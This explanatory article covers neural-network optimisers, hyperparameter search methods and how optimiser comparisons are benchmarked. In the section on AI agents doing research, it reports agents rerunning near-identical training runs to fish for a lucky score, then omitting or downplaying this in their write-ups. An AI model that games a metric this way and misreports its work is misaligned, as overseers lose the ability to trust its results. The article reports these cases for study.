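# Choosing Optimisers and Hyperparameters by Trial: What Tuning Experiments and Ablation Studies Establish

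## Optimisers, hyperparameters and what a training run measures

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means finding good values for them. Anyone who trains a network has to choose an optimiser, which is the rule for changing the weights, and set the hyperparameters, which are quantities that training does not learn, such as the size of each change. Theory narrows these choices only a little, so practitioners mostly make them by trial. They train the network several times under different settings and keep the settings that work best. To find out which parts of a finished training recipe matter, they remove or replace one part and train again, which is called an ablation.

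Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, cite a list of well over a hundred proposed training methods and observe that the vast majority of practitioners never use any of them. Choosing an optimiser carefully can still save money. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, put pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from raw text, at over 95 per cent of the training cost of the DeepSeek V3 model. An optimiser that needs a tenth less data would save close to a tenth of that cost.

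### Loss, gradient, batch and step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model it is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, write the training loss as a plain average over the N examples in the training set:

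```
J(w) = (1/N) * [ loss(example 1; w) + ... + loss(example N; w) ]
```

The gradient of the loss J contains one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Moving every weight a short way against its gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for each move would take far too much computation, so the training program estimates it by averaging over a small random sample, called a batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Each step uses one batch to compute one gradient and change the weights once, and a run typically consists of many thousands of steps.

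Training is meant to produce a network that does well on new examples, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee this. Experimenters therefore hold back some data and measure the loss on it, called the validation loss. Dahl and colleagues score training methods on held-out error for this reason, and accept that overfitting then complicates the comparison. This was hardly a problem in the language-model runs of Wen and colleagues, where training and validation loss followed roughly the same trend under every optimiser.

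A training run is partly random because the weights start at random values and the data comes in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a small gap between two optimisers may be due to chance.

### Three update rules

Let g be the gradient from the current batch, w the weights and lr the learning rate, which scales every change. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum is then

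```
m      = beta * m + g
w_next = w - lr * m
```

The momentum m is a running sum of past gradients in which older ones count for less. With beta at 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has about 35 per cent of its original weight. Directions that persist from batch to batch add up, while noise that keeps changing sign partly cancels. If the gradient stayed constant at g, m would grow towards g / (1 - beta), which is ten times g when beta is 0.9. Raising beta therefore lengthens the steps as well as smoothing them, so the best learning rate changes with beta.

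SGD applies one learning rate to all weights, though their gradients can differ in size by orders of magnitude. AdamW rescales each weight separately:

```
m      = beta1 * m + (1 - beta1) * g
v      = beta2 * v + (1 - beta2) * g^2
w_next = w - lr * m / (sqrt(v) + eps) - lr * wd * w
```

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square, both kept for each weight. Dividing m by the square root of v removes the gradient's scale, so weights with steady gradients of 0.001 and 10 both move by about lr per step. A weight whose gradient flips sign at random hardly moves, because its m stays near zero while its v does not. The small constant eps prevents division by zero. Since m and v start at zero, implementations also divide them by 1 - beta1^t and 1 - beta2^t at step t, a correction that fades as training goes on.

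The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With lr at 0.008 and wd at 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.08 per cent per step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to keep this term out of the division by sqrt(v). Earlier implementations of Adam, its predecessor, added the decay to the gradient, so the division weakened it for weights with large gradients. Moving it outside reduced test error on image classification by a relative 15 per cent. The paper's version also left the base learning rate out of the decay term. The form above, which Wen and colleagues use, multiplies the decay by lr, so doubling the learning rate doubles the decay.

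Muon starts from the fact that most weights sit in matrices, one or more per layer, by which the layer multiplies its input. AdamW ignores that arrangement and treats a matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon keeps a momentum matrix M for each weight matrix W, with gradient matrix G, and transforms M as a whole:

```
M      = mu * M + G
W_next = W - lr * M (M^T M)^(-1/2) - lr * wd * W
```

M^T is M with rows and columns exchanged. To see what the factor (M^T M)^(-1/2) does, write M in its singular value decomposition, M = U S V^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors, the singular values. Then M^T M = V S^2 V^T, its inverse square root is V S^(-1) V^T, and the product with M is U V^T. The stretching factors have dropped out. If M is a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal, the update has 1 and 1. A momentum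 matrix that a few strong directions dominate thus gives an update of equal strength in all of them. (For matrices wider than they are tall, the equivalent expression is (M M^T)^(-1/2) M.)

Computing an inverse square root exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of a polynomial in the matrix, the Newton-Schulz iteration. The approximation is loose. With the usual coefficients, a singular value of exactly 1 is about 0.70 after the fifth round. The iteration is also the time-consuming part of Muon. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which proposes a faster version, reports that the iteration takes 2 to 17 per cent of total running time, depending on the batch size and the hardware set-up.

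In practice, a Muon run uses two optimisers. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, its Muon optimiser is only for the two-dimensional weights of hidden layers, and a standard method such as AdamW should train the biases and embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Wen and colleagues therefore list nine hyperparameters for Muon, including two learning rates.

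### The settings around the rule

Batch size determines how noisy each gradient is. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, give the standard argument for SGD. If the examples in a batch of size B are independent, the variance of the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/B, and the variance of the resulting change to the weights is proportional to lr^2 / B. Keeping that quantity constant when the batch grows from B to B' requires

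```
lr' = lr * sqrt(B' / B)
```

Khona and colleagues' rule doubles the learning rate when the batch is four times as large. An older rule scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch, so it would quadruple the rate. Khona and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and prefer it for large jumps in batch size because it is the safer of the two. For the same amount of data, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Training on 24 billion tokens takes about 45,800 steps with 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch, and would take 240 steps with 100 million tokens per batch, the largest size they tried.

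The learning rate rarely stays constant during a run. A schedule usually raises it from near zero over the first steps (warm-up), because early gradients are large and erratic and AdamW's averages rest on very few batches, and then lowers it towards the end (decay). An example in the PyTorch documentation raises the rate linearly from a tenth of its full value over 20 steps, then lowers it along a cosine curve over 80. Decay probably helps because, by the variance formula, cutting lr by a factor of ten cuts the variance of each update by a factor of a hundred, so the weights can settle. AdamW already rescales every weight, but it can still benefit from a schedule. When Loshchilov and Hutter used it to train an image classifier for 100 passes through the data, cosine decay gave clearly better results than a constant rate or a rate that dropped at passes 30, 60 and 80.

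Gradient clipping guards against the occasional batch with a huge gradient. If the overall length of the gradient g exceeds a threshold c, the program scales the whole gradient down to length c, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. That is, it replaces g with g * min(1, c / length of g).

With the constants in the update rule, this makes eight settings that researchers commonly sweep for AdamW. The table gives the values Wen and colleagues settled on for one of their smaller language models.

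| Setting | What it controls | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (lr) | Size of every step, at the schedule's peak | 0.008 |
| Weight decay (wd) | Shrinkage of the weights | 0.1 |
| Warm-up | Number of steps before the peak | 2,000 |
| beta1 | Averaging time of the gradient | 0.9 |
| beta2 | Averaging time of the squared gradient | 0.98 |
| eps | Floor under the division | 10^-10 |
| Clipping threshold | Largest gradient length allowed | 2 |
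| Batch size | Sequences per step | 128 |

A configuration assigns a value to every setting. With eight settings and five candidate values for each, there are 5^8 = 390,625 configurations. If each took an hour to train, one machine would need more than 44 years to train them all, even with a single seed per configuration.

### Two yardsticks, and how each gives a speedup

To show that a new optimiser is faster, researchers need a baseline, meaning an existing method to compare it with, and a measure of speed. The baseline for language models is usually AdamW, and two measures of speed are in common use.

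In the first kind of comparison, both methods train on the same amount of data and the experimenter compares their final validation losses. A run planned for 20 billion tokens and inspected after 10 billion can't substitute for a run planned for 10 billion, because its learning rate is still high. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross as the learning rate decayed, and the method that led at the halfway point finished behind.

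A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they convert it into data. For each model size they fit a curve to AdamW's final losses at several amounts of data D,

```
loss(D) = a * D^(-b) + c
```

and solve for the amount at which AdamW would have matched the new optimiser's loss. That amount, divided by the data the new optimiser actually used, is the speedup. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach what the other method reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

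Converting a loss gap into a speedup is sensitive to small errors because the loss curve is nearly flat at these data sizes. Wen and colleagues also publish a formula for AdamW's loss as a function of model size and data, which gives a loss of about 2.90 for a model with 1.2 billion weights trained on 24 billion tokens. Ten per cent more data lowers that by only about 0.009, and 40 per cent more by about 0.03. A speedup of 1.1 at this size therefore corresponds to a loss gap only about three times the formula's typical error of 0.003.

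The other yardstick fixes the quality and measures the time or computation needed to reach it. AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues designed, does this with a set of workloads, each a fixed combination of model, dataset, loss and target with a limit on running time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which one workload requires an image classifier to reduce its validation error to 22.6 per cent, with a basic limit of just under 14 hours on four A100 graphics processors. A method that does not reach the target in time scores nothing on that workload, however close it came.

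The speedup here is the baseline's time divided by the new method's time. The package page for the *Muon optimizer* reports that Muon cut the record for training an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset, from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one A100. That is a speedup of 1.27, but a time saving of 21 per cent, not 27. The result also depends on how hard the target is to reach. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every AlgoPerf target 10 per cent easier, their baseline needed only about 5 per cent of its former time on predicting advertisement clicks, but about 75 per cent on language modelling.

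Training can be measured in steps to a target instead of seconds, but this ignores how long each step takes. The omission matters for matrix-based optimisers such as Muon, which do extra computation to transform whole matrices. Wen and colleagues count tokens, on the grounds that a good implementation keeps the extra computation below 10 per cent. But a speedup of 1.1 in data saves no time if each step takes 10 per cent longer. If the Newton-Schulz iteration took 17 per cent of the running time, the top of the range above, the same method would be slower than AdamW in running time. Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored their submissions by steps, and one of their two Muon implementations did slightly better than it had by time. The rescoring still counted every run that had exhausted its time limit as a failure, so it may understate what methods with slow steps gain when only steps count.

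## Why settings are found by trial, and how the search is run

The case for choosing settings by trial rests on three claims: the best setting differs between tasks, practitioners cannot calculate it from theory, and trial runs are reliable enough to learn from without taking too much computation. If any of these were false, practitioners could do as well by copying published settings or calculating their own.

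Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, focus mainly on how the best settings vary between tasks. They argue that if the settings that suit a small classifier of handwritten digits also suited a machine translation model, the number of settings a method had wouldn't matter, because tuning would take little compute and happen only once. Their results suggest that settings don't transfer that well. They tried at least 200 random configurations of NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, across eight AlgoPerf workloads, and the best overall configuration reached the targets on at most five. Studies that tune each workload separately also end up with different learning rates.

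### The limit that moves with the learning rate

The textbook result about learning rates concerns a loss shaped like a bowl. Suppose there is a single weight w and the loss is J(w) = (a/2) * w^2, where a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is a * w, so one step of gradient descent gives

```
w_next = w - lr * a * w = (1 - lr * a) * w
```

The weight approaches the minimum at 0 if the factor 1 - lr * a lies between -1 and 1, which requires lr < 2/a. Above that value, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With many weights, the bowl has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature, L, sets the limit lr < 2/L. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another, where the limit is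 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the error in the steep direction shrinks by a fifth at every step. At 0.11 it grows by a fifth, and after 50 steps it is about 9,000 times its original size.

This looks like a recipe. Measure L, then set the learning rate below 2/L, or to 1/L, which is the usual advice. The loss of a neural network is not a bowl, but at any point in training one can still compute the curvature in the most steeply curved direction, which optimisation researchers call the sharpness. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.)

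Cohen and colleagues trained many kinds of networks by gradient descent on the whole training set, which removes batch noise, and measured the sharpness during training. It rose until it reached 2/lr, the value at which the bowl calculation predicts divergence. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction and the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/lr, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches. They called this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and levelled off at about 300, the new value of 2/lr.

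The calculation fails because L, which was supposed to determine the learning rate, itself depends on the learning rate. One example is VGG, a standard image classifier. At the start of training its sharpness is 6.3, which permits any learning rate up to 0.32. With tiny steps, the sharpness later climbs to about 2,228, which permits only 0.0009. The limit therefore varies by a factor of 350 depending on when the sharpness is measured. In practice the network trains to completion in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, whereas staying below the limit throughout would take at least 16,622 steps. Updating the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step did clearly worse than a constant rate of 1 over the initial sharpness, even though the constant rate often made the loss go up.

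What keeps such a run from diverging is a term that the bowl calculation leaves out. Suppose the weights swing around a centre point c along the steepest direction u, so that w = c + x * u, with x alternately positive and negative. If one expands the loss to third order and averages over the swings, the gradient is approximately

```
average gradient = gradient of J at c + (1/2) * (average of x^2) * gradient of S at c
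```

where S is the sharpness. Moving against this gradient lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. Wider swings push the weights harder towards flatter regions, and in flatter regions the swings die down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a differential equation for the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. In simulations of six types of network, the equation closely matched the smoothed loss curves of the real runs. This is a considerable advance on the 2/L rule, but the theory still can't rank one learning rate above another. In the equation, the learning rate controls the strength of a hidden penalty on curvature, and the theory doesn't cover how that penalty affects what the network learns. The simulations need too much computation for larger networks, become less accurate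 as the learning rate grows, and don't cover momentum or training in batches. Nearly everybody trains in batches, and the 2021 experiments found that the sharpness then need not settle at any value that can be predicted from the hyperparameters.

According to the analysis, the learning rate in RMSProp, which is roughly AdamW without momentum or weight decay, does not simply set the size of a step. When the learning rate is large, doubling it makes v, the running average of squared gradients, about four times as large, so the ratio lr / sqrt(v) stays about the same. The learning rate then affects training only through the hidden penalty.

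### The border between training and diverging

There may be no simple threshold learning rate below which training succeeds and above which it fails. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the border between success and failure for a tiny network with 16 hidden units and 272 weights. Each picture is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 points, so it takes almost 17 million training runs. In five of the six set-ups, each point combines two learning rates, one per layer. In the sixth, it combines a single learning rate with the average value of the starting weights. Sohl-Dickstein zoomed in on the border about fifty times, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six set-ups, including one that trained on small batches.

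Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment on a model closer to current practice, a transformer (the network design behind language models). It had 95,973 weights and learned with Adam to predict Shakespeare's works one character at a time. A region of stable training again had a ragged border, with an estimated dimension between 1.54 and 1.98, where a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area 2. Some of the raggedness may come from how convergence was defined. A run counted as converged only if its late losses varied little and stayed below 0.4, so two nearly identical runs can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Still, even a simple loss seems to be enough to produce a fractal border. According to *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), adding a cosine ripple to a bowl-shaped loss does so once the ripple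 is strong enough to give the bowl extra dips.

Coarse trials remain reasonable despite these findings, because a practitioner who tries learning rates a factor of two apart will never notice detail at the fifth decimal place. But it is harder to predict exactly where training fails, or to tune hyperparameters by following their gradient, because close to the border a tiny change of setting can determine whether training succeeds. The position of the border matters more in daily work. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best-performing settings typically lie close to it. A sweep of learning rates should therefore continue until runs start to fail, because one that stops earlier may miss the best value. A setting right at the border is risky for an expensive run, though, since any other change to the recipe may move the border.

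### Optimisers without a learning rate

An optimiser that worked out its own learning rate would remove the most important setting from the search. Theory offers a starting point for such methods. For a convex loss (a bowl, possibly with kinks) whose gradients are never longer than G, the best constant learning rate for a run of K steps is

```
lr = D / (G * sqrt(K))
```

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Nobody knows D before training, so learning-rate-free optimisers estimate it during the run. DoG, short for "distance over gradients", uses the greatest distance that the weights have moved from their starting point so far. Prodigy descends from a method that computes a lower bound on D, and adds Adam's rescaling of each weight. Mechanic starts from a different theory and wraps a learning-rate tuner around any existing optimiser.

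Kasimbeg and colleagues tested these and several others on the eight AlgoPerf workloads. They first used the defaults from papers and public code, without a schedule or weight decay, because the methods are meant to spare the user such choices. Only one method reached any target, and it did so on only one workload. On translation, Prodigy scored 0.57 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation for which higher is better, while NadamW scored 30.07. On one speech recognition workload, DoG got 47 per cent of words wrong and NadamW 8 per cent.

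That comparison favoured the baselines, because the researchers had searched for a good NadamW configuration on these same workloads but had used the other methods as published. So they also searched for better settings for five of the learning-rate-free methods, running 200 random configurations of each method's remaining settings on all eight workloads. Only Prodigy and Mechanic had any configuration that succeeded on more than two workloads, so the researchers continued with those two. They repeated the search with other planned run lengths and retrained the best three configurations for each length with five seeds. The two methods now reached four or five targets and ranked third and fourth overall, behind the baselines.

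The researchers could not detect any benefit from having one fewer setting to tune, although a gain would be expected because the same 200 trials cover the remaining settings more densely. The methods also still needed a schedule, which requires a planned run length. The experiment took this length from the benchmark's time limit for each workload, but someone with a new task has no such figure to use.

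Calibration greatly improved both methods, so better defaults are possible. But finding them took 1,600 training runs per method for each planned run length, which only shifts the trials from the user to the method's designer. The search also used all eight workloads, which left none for testing the resulting defaults. The evidence so far suggests that better update rules have not made tuning unnecessary, but it comes from one benchmark and from methods published up to about 2023.

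### Grid search and random search

A tuning experiment needs a search space, meaning the ranges or lists of values to try, and a rule for picking configurations from it. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. It is easy to understand and to run in parallel, but each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs.

Random search draws each configuration at random from the same ranges. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared it with a large earlier study that had used grid and manual search. Random search over the same space found models as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time, because usually only a few hyperparameters matter on any one dataset, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Suppose the learning rate matters and weight decay hardly does. Nine runs on a three-by-three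 grid then test only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random runs test nine different learning rates.

Sixty random trials have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the best 5 per cent of the search space, however many hyperparameters there are. Each trial has a 5 per cent chance of landing in that region, so the chance that all n trials miss it is 0.95^n, which is 0.046 for n = 60. By the same reasoning, the 200 trials in the AlgoPerf experiment had an 87 per cent chance of including one from the best 1 per cent.

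This guarantee is limited, because "the best 5 per cent" is a share of the search space, and a configuration within it may still be far from the optimum. If two settings matter and the good region is a square covering 5 per cent of the area, it spans 22 per cent of each range. If eight settings matter equally, a box with 5 per cent of the volume spans 69 per cent of each range, and a configuration from that box may be mediocre. The calculation also assumes that the search space contains good values and that the experimenter can identify the best trial despite the noise from seeds.

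Two refinements are common. Researchers usually sample learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that a trial is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 0.01 and 0.02. The AlgoPerf search drew them from 0.0001 to 0.05. Uniform sampling over that range would put 98 per cent of the trials above 0.001, while logarithmic sampling puts 63 per cent there. The second refinement is to replace purely random points, which clump and leave gaps, with low-discrepancy sequences, which spread the points more evenly. Criteo AI Lab's *Hyper-parameter optimization algorithms* recommends this method, called quasi-random search, and the AlgoPerf experiment used it.

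### Learning from earlier trials

Random search takes no account of the results so far. Bayesian optimisation does. After each trial it fits a statistical model to all the results, which gives a predicted loss for every untried configuration along with a measure of uncertainty. It then picks the configuration with the best prospects, runs it, and refits the model. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) introduced two methods of this kind for neural networks, both based on a criterion called expected improvement. If the best loss so far is b, and the model predicts a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s for a new configuration, the expected improvement is

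```
EI = (b - m) * Phi(z) + s * phi(z),   with z = (b - m) / s
```

where phi is the standard normal density and Phi its cumulative version. Say the best loss so far is 3.30. Configuration A has a predicted loss of 3.29 with an uncertainty of 0.005, and its expected improvement is 0.010. Configuration B has a worse predicted loss, 3.31, but an uncertainty of 0.05, and its expected improvement is 0.015. The method tries B first, since B has a fair chance of being much better and a bad result costs only one run.

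Bayesian optimisation has to run its trials at least partly in sequence, while random trials can all run at once. A more basic weakness, as Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, is that it needs a search space as its input and doesn't help construct one. When only a few trials are possible, its success depends heavily on the quality of that space. The same goes for grid and random search. In the researchers' view, all these methods replace the problem of finding good settings with that of finding a good search space, which still comes from expert intuition.

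### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving saves computation by stopping poor configurations before they finish training. With 64 configurations and a full training run of 64 hours, the method first trains every configuration for one hour and keeps the better half. It then trains the 32 survivors for two hours each and keeps the better half again. It continues halving the number of configurations and doubling the training time until a single configuration gets the full 64 hours. Each of the seven rounds takes 64 hours of training, for a total of 448, while training all 64 configurations to the end would take 4,096.

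The method assumes that early losses rank the configurations well enough that the one that would end up best is never in the worse half when the experimenter makes a cut. This is doubtful for learning rates, because a high rate keeps the loss up until the schedule lowers the rate, and loss curves can then cross, as they did in the runs of Wen and colleagues. If the experimenter cuts runs in the middle of a long schedule, the method will therefore tend to favour configurations whose loss falls quickly at first, such as those with a lower learning rate.

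One way round this is to give every round its own short schedule, complete with decay, so that the early results are finished results for short runs. But the survivors then have to restart training in each round (the figure of 448 hours allows for that), and the approach assumes that the best settings for a one-hour run are also the best for a 64-hour run. Hyperband, a common extension, runs several such tournaments, some of which start with few configurations and long first rounds. This reduces the harm from misleading early losses, but it also saves less compute.

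### Search by AI agents

With all of these procedures, people have always had to decide which hyperparameters to include, what ranges to try, and when a surprising result is worth investigating further. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether AI agents can make these decisions. The agents are language models that edit the training code, launch runs, read the results and decide what to try next.

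Much of this testing uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition started by the researcher Keller Jordan, in which participants train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Its optimiser track fixes the training data and the model, which has 124 million weights. Participants may change only the optimiser and settings such as the initial weights, the learning rate, the schedule and the weight decay. The recipe that needs the fewest steps to bring the validation loss down to 3.28 wins, however long each step takes. Entries must also pass a statistical test that guards against lucky seeds. A single trial takes an hour or two on one graphics processor, so the track is well suited to testing what thousands of trials can achieve.

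Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, had two agents work on the track for two weeks, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry at the time. The agents were good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining published techniques. They could also read the competition's public entries, and their final recipes rely on variants of Muon that human participants had devised. In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, though mostly just to check on progress.

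The logs also show the agents making mistakes that human researchers make. When the agents tried a new optimiser, they sometimes tuned the settings specific to it without first retuning basic ones such as the learning rate. An optimiser is at a disadvantage when it runs at a learning rate chosen for another, and Prime Intellect suspects that the agents dropped some promising directions for this reason. It gives the example of the matrix-based optimisers Shampoo and SOAP, which the agents dropped in the first round. They later returned to SOAP, and both agents' best final recipes use it for part of the network. One of the agents also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, which is the mistake that makes successive halving unreliable.

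In August Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a report on a larger experiment with 153 runs across 18 models. The agents had no internet access, so they could no longer copy new entries from the leaderboard. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models arrived at similar ideas.

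The models differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker ones gave up on a whole family of methods after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and went back to rejected settings after the recipe had changed. One of them found two changes that each did harm alone but helped together, which changing one setting at a time would have missed. Because of abuses in earlier runs, a record now required the average of eight runs on fixed seeds to beat 3.27859, slightly below the official target. Prime Intellect warns that its own comparison is noisy. Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day, a larger gap than separated several neighbouring models in the ranking.

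METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, gives two reasons for caution about evidence from the speedrun in general. The models may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, and cutting off internet access doesn't fix that. The public record also contains mainly ideas that worked, so it is hard to tell how many ideas failed for each one that succeeded.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, used an agent differently. Their system, OPAL, follows a single training run and rewrites the optimiser's code as it proceeds. They intend it for tasks with no tuned recipe and too little computing power for a sweep. They moved the speedrun model to Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and separately cut its batch size to a quarter. In each case OPAL matched or beat the best of five leaderboard recipes. Their test on a small Amharic language model is the most informative because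 they also ran an ordinary learning-rate sweep. Lower is better in the table.

| Training recipe for the Amharic model | Bits per sentence on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with a swept learning rate | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 |

Tuning one number gained 2.59 bits, slightly more than the agent gained in a single run in which it could change the whole optimiser. Starting from the tuned recipe, the agent added only another 0.16 bits. The single run is still a good result for someone who can do only one. But a sweep might also have closed part of the gap on image generation, where Bai and colleagues compared the system with official recipes. By their account, that field usually does not sweep optimiser settings.

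*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, outside optimiser search, set by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two agents 3,000 processor hours each to invent a method for post-training, the phase that follows pretraining, and compared their results with a recent human method that the agents had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both agents reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

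## What it means to say an optimiser has been tuned

Papers that introduce an optimiser nearly always compare it with a "tuned" baseline, but the word covers very different amounts of work. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) lists what the inventors of several popular optimisers tried. The 2013 paper on SGD with momentum used four momentum values and four learning rates. The Adam paper used five learning rates, two values of beta1 and three of beta2. The AdamW paper used twelve learning rates and ten strengths of weight decay. For Adagrad, an early method that rescales the updates to each weight, the list gives only the selection criterion, performance on held-out data.

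A tuning protocol is the full description of such a search: the search space, the rule for sampling from it, the tuning budget, the length of each run, and the selection metric used to pick the best trial. Calling AdamW "tuned" means only that somebody ran some protocol and kept the best configuration it produced. A different protocol may produce a different best configuration, and may also change how two optimisers rank. Several groups have measured the size of this effect by repeating published comparisons and changing only the protocol.

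### What belongs to the optimiser

Judging whether a search was fair requires first deciding which settings it should have covered. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as an update rule together with the hyperparameters that the experimenter leaves free. SGD with a free momentum setting is then a different optimiser from SGD with momentum fixed at 0.9, and Adam with a tuned eps is a different optimiser from Adam with eps at its usual 10^-8. This definition resolves several apparent contradictions in the literature, because two papers that both report on "Adam" may have tested different optimisers.

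Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, offers a vocabulary for the same decision, giving every hyperparameter in an experiment one of three roles. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter is one the experimenter must tune separately for each value of the scientific one to keep the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps a single value throughout. In an experiment on whether a deeper network does better, the number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value changes with depth. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, can be fixed if the experimenter accepts that the conclusion may hold only for that function.

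Whether a hyperparameter is scientific, nuisance or fixed depends on the question being studied. In a comparison of optimisers, the choice of optimiser is scientific and its learning rate is a nuisance. In a study of whether warm-up helps AdamW, the warm-up length is scientific and the optimiser is fixed. Fixing a setting saves trials but narrows the conclusion, while treating it as a nuisance keeps the conclusion broad but spreads the same number of trials over more dimensions. An experimenter with few trials can't avoid this trade-off, but can report which settings were fixed and at what values.

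### Why Adam should never lose to momentum

For some pairs of optimisers, the result of a perfect search follows from algebra. Leaving out weight decay, Adam changes the weights by

```
lr * m / (sqrt(v) + eps)
```

where m and v are, as before, the running averages of the gradient and of its square. The constant eps is normally tiny. If it is much larger than sqrt(v), however, the denominator is practically eps for every weight, and the change becomes

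```
(lr / eps) * m
```

The update no longer rescales individual weights, so it is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of lr/eps, if momentum is an average as in Adam. Adam's average multiplies each new gradient by (1 - beta1), while the SGD formula given earlier adds gradients without that factor. The equivalent learning rate in that formula is therefore lr * (1 - beta1) / eps. With eps at 1,000, Adam needs a learning rate of 1,000 to match SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. A suitable schedule also has to cancel Adam's correction for starting its averages at zero, and AdamW's weight decay has to be much smaller because the update rule multiplies it by lr.

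Choi and colleagues define one optimiser as a special case of another if, for every setting of the first, there is a sequence of settings of the second whose updates come arbitrarily close to it, whatever the earlier weights and gradients. Plain SGD is a special case of momentum, with the momentum set to 0. Momentum is a special case of Adam, in the limit of large eps, and of the version of RMSProp that includes momentum. So, for any network and data, a perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than a perfectly tuned momentum method on the measure used for tuning.

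The algebra showing that Adam can match momentum assumes perfect tuning, and it would be of little practical use if a real search might never reach the settings required. Choi and colleagues therefore tested Adam at realistic tuning budgets, on workloads ranging from a small image classifier to a transformer language model. They allowed 10, 50 or 100 trials per optimiser depending on the workload, varied every optimiser setting along with the learning-rate schedule, and ran five times as many trials as the budget to estimate the uncertainty by resampling. They also sampled eps and the ratio lr/eps, instead of eps and lr separately, since a large eps is useless without a large learning rate to match.

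On the four workloads of the main comparison, no optimiser did worse than any of its special cases by more than the error bars, either in final error or in steps to a target. On the transformer, Adam reached the target in 60 per cent as many steps as momentum, but on a 32-layer residual network (a standard image classifier), all the optimisers finished about level. The best value of eps varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four workloads. With eps at 9,475, a larger residual network trained with NAdam, a close relative of Adam, reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The best earlier result with momentum and ordinary image processing was 76.5 per cent.

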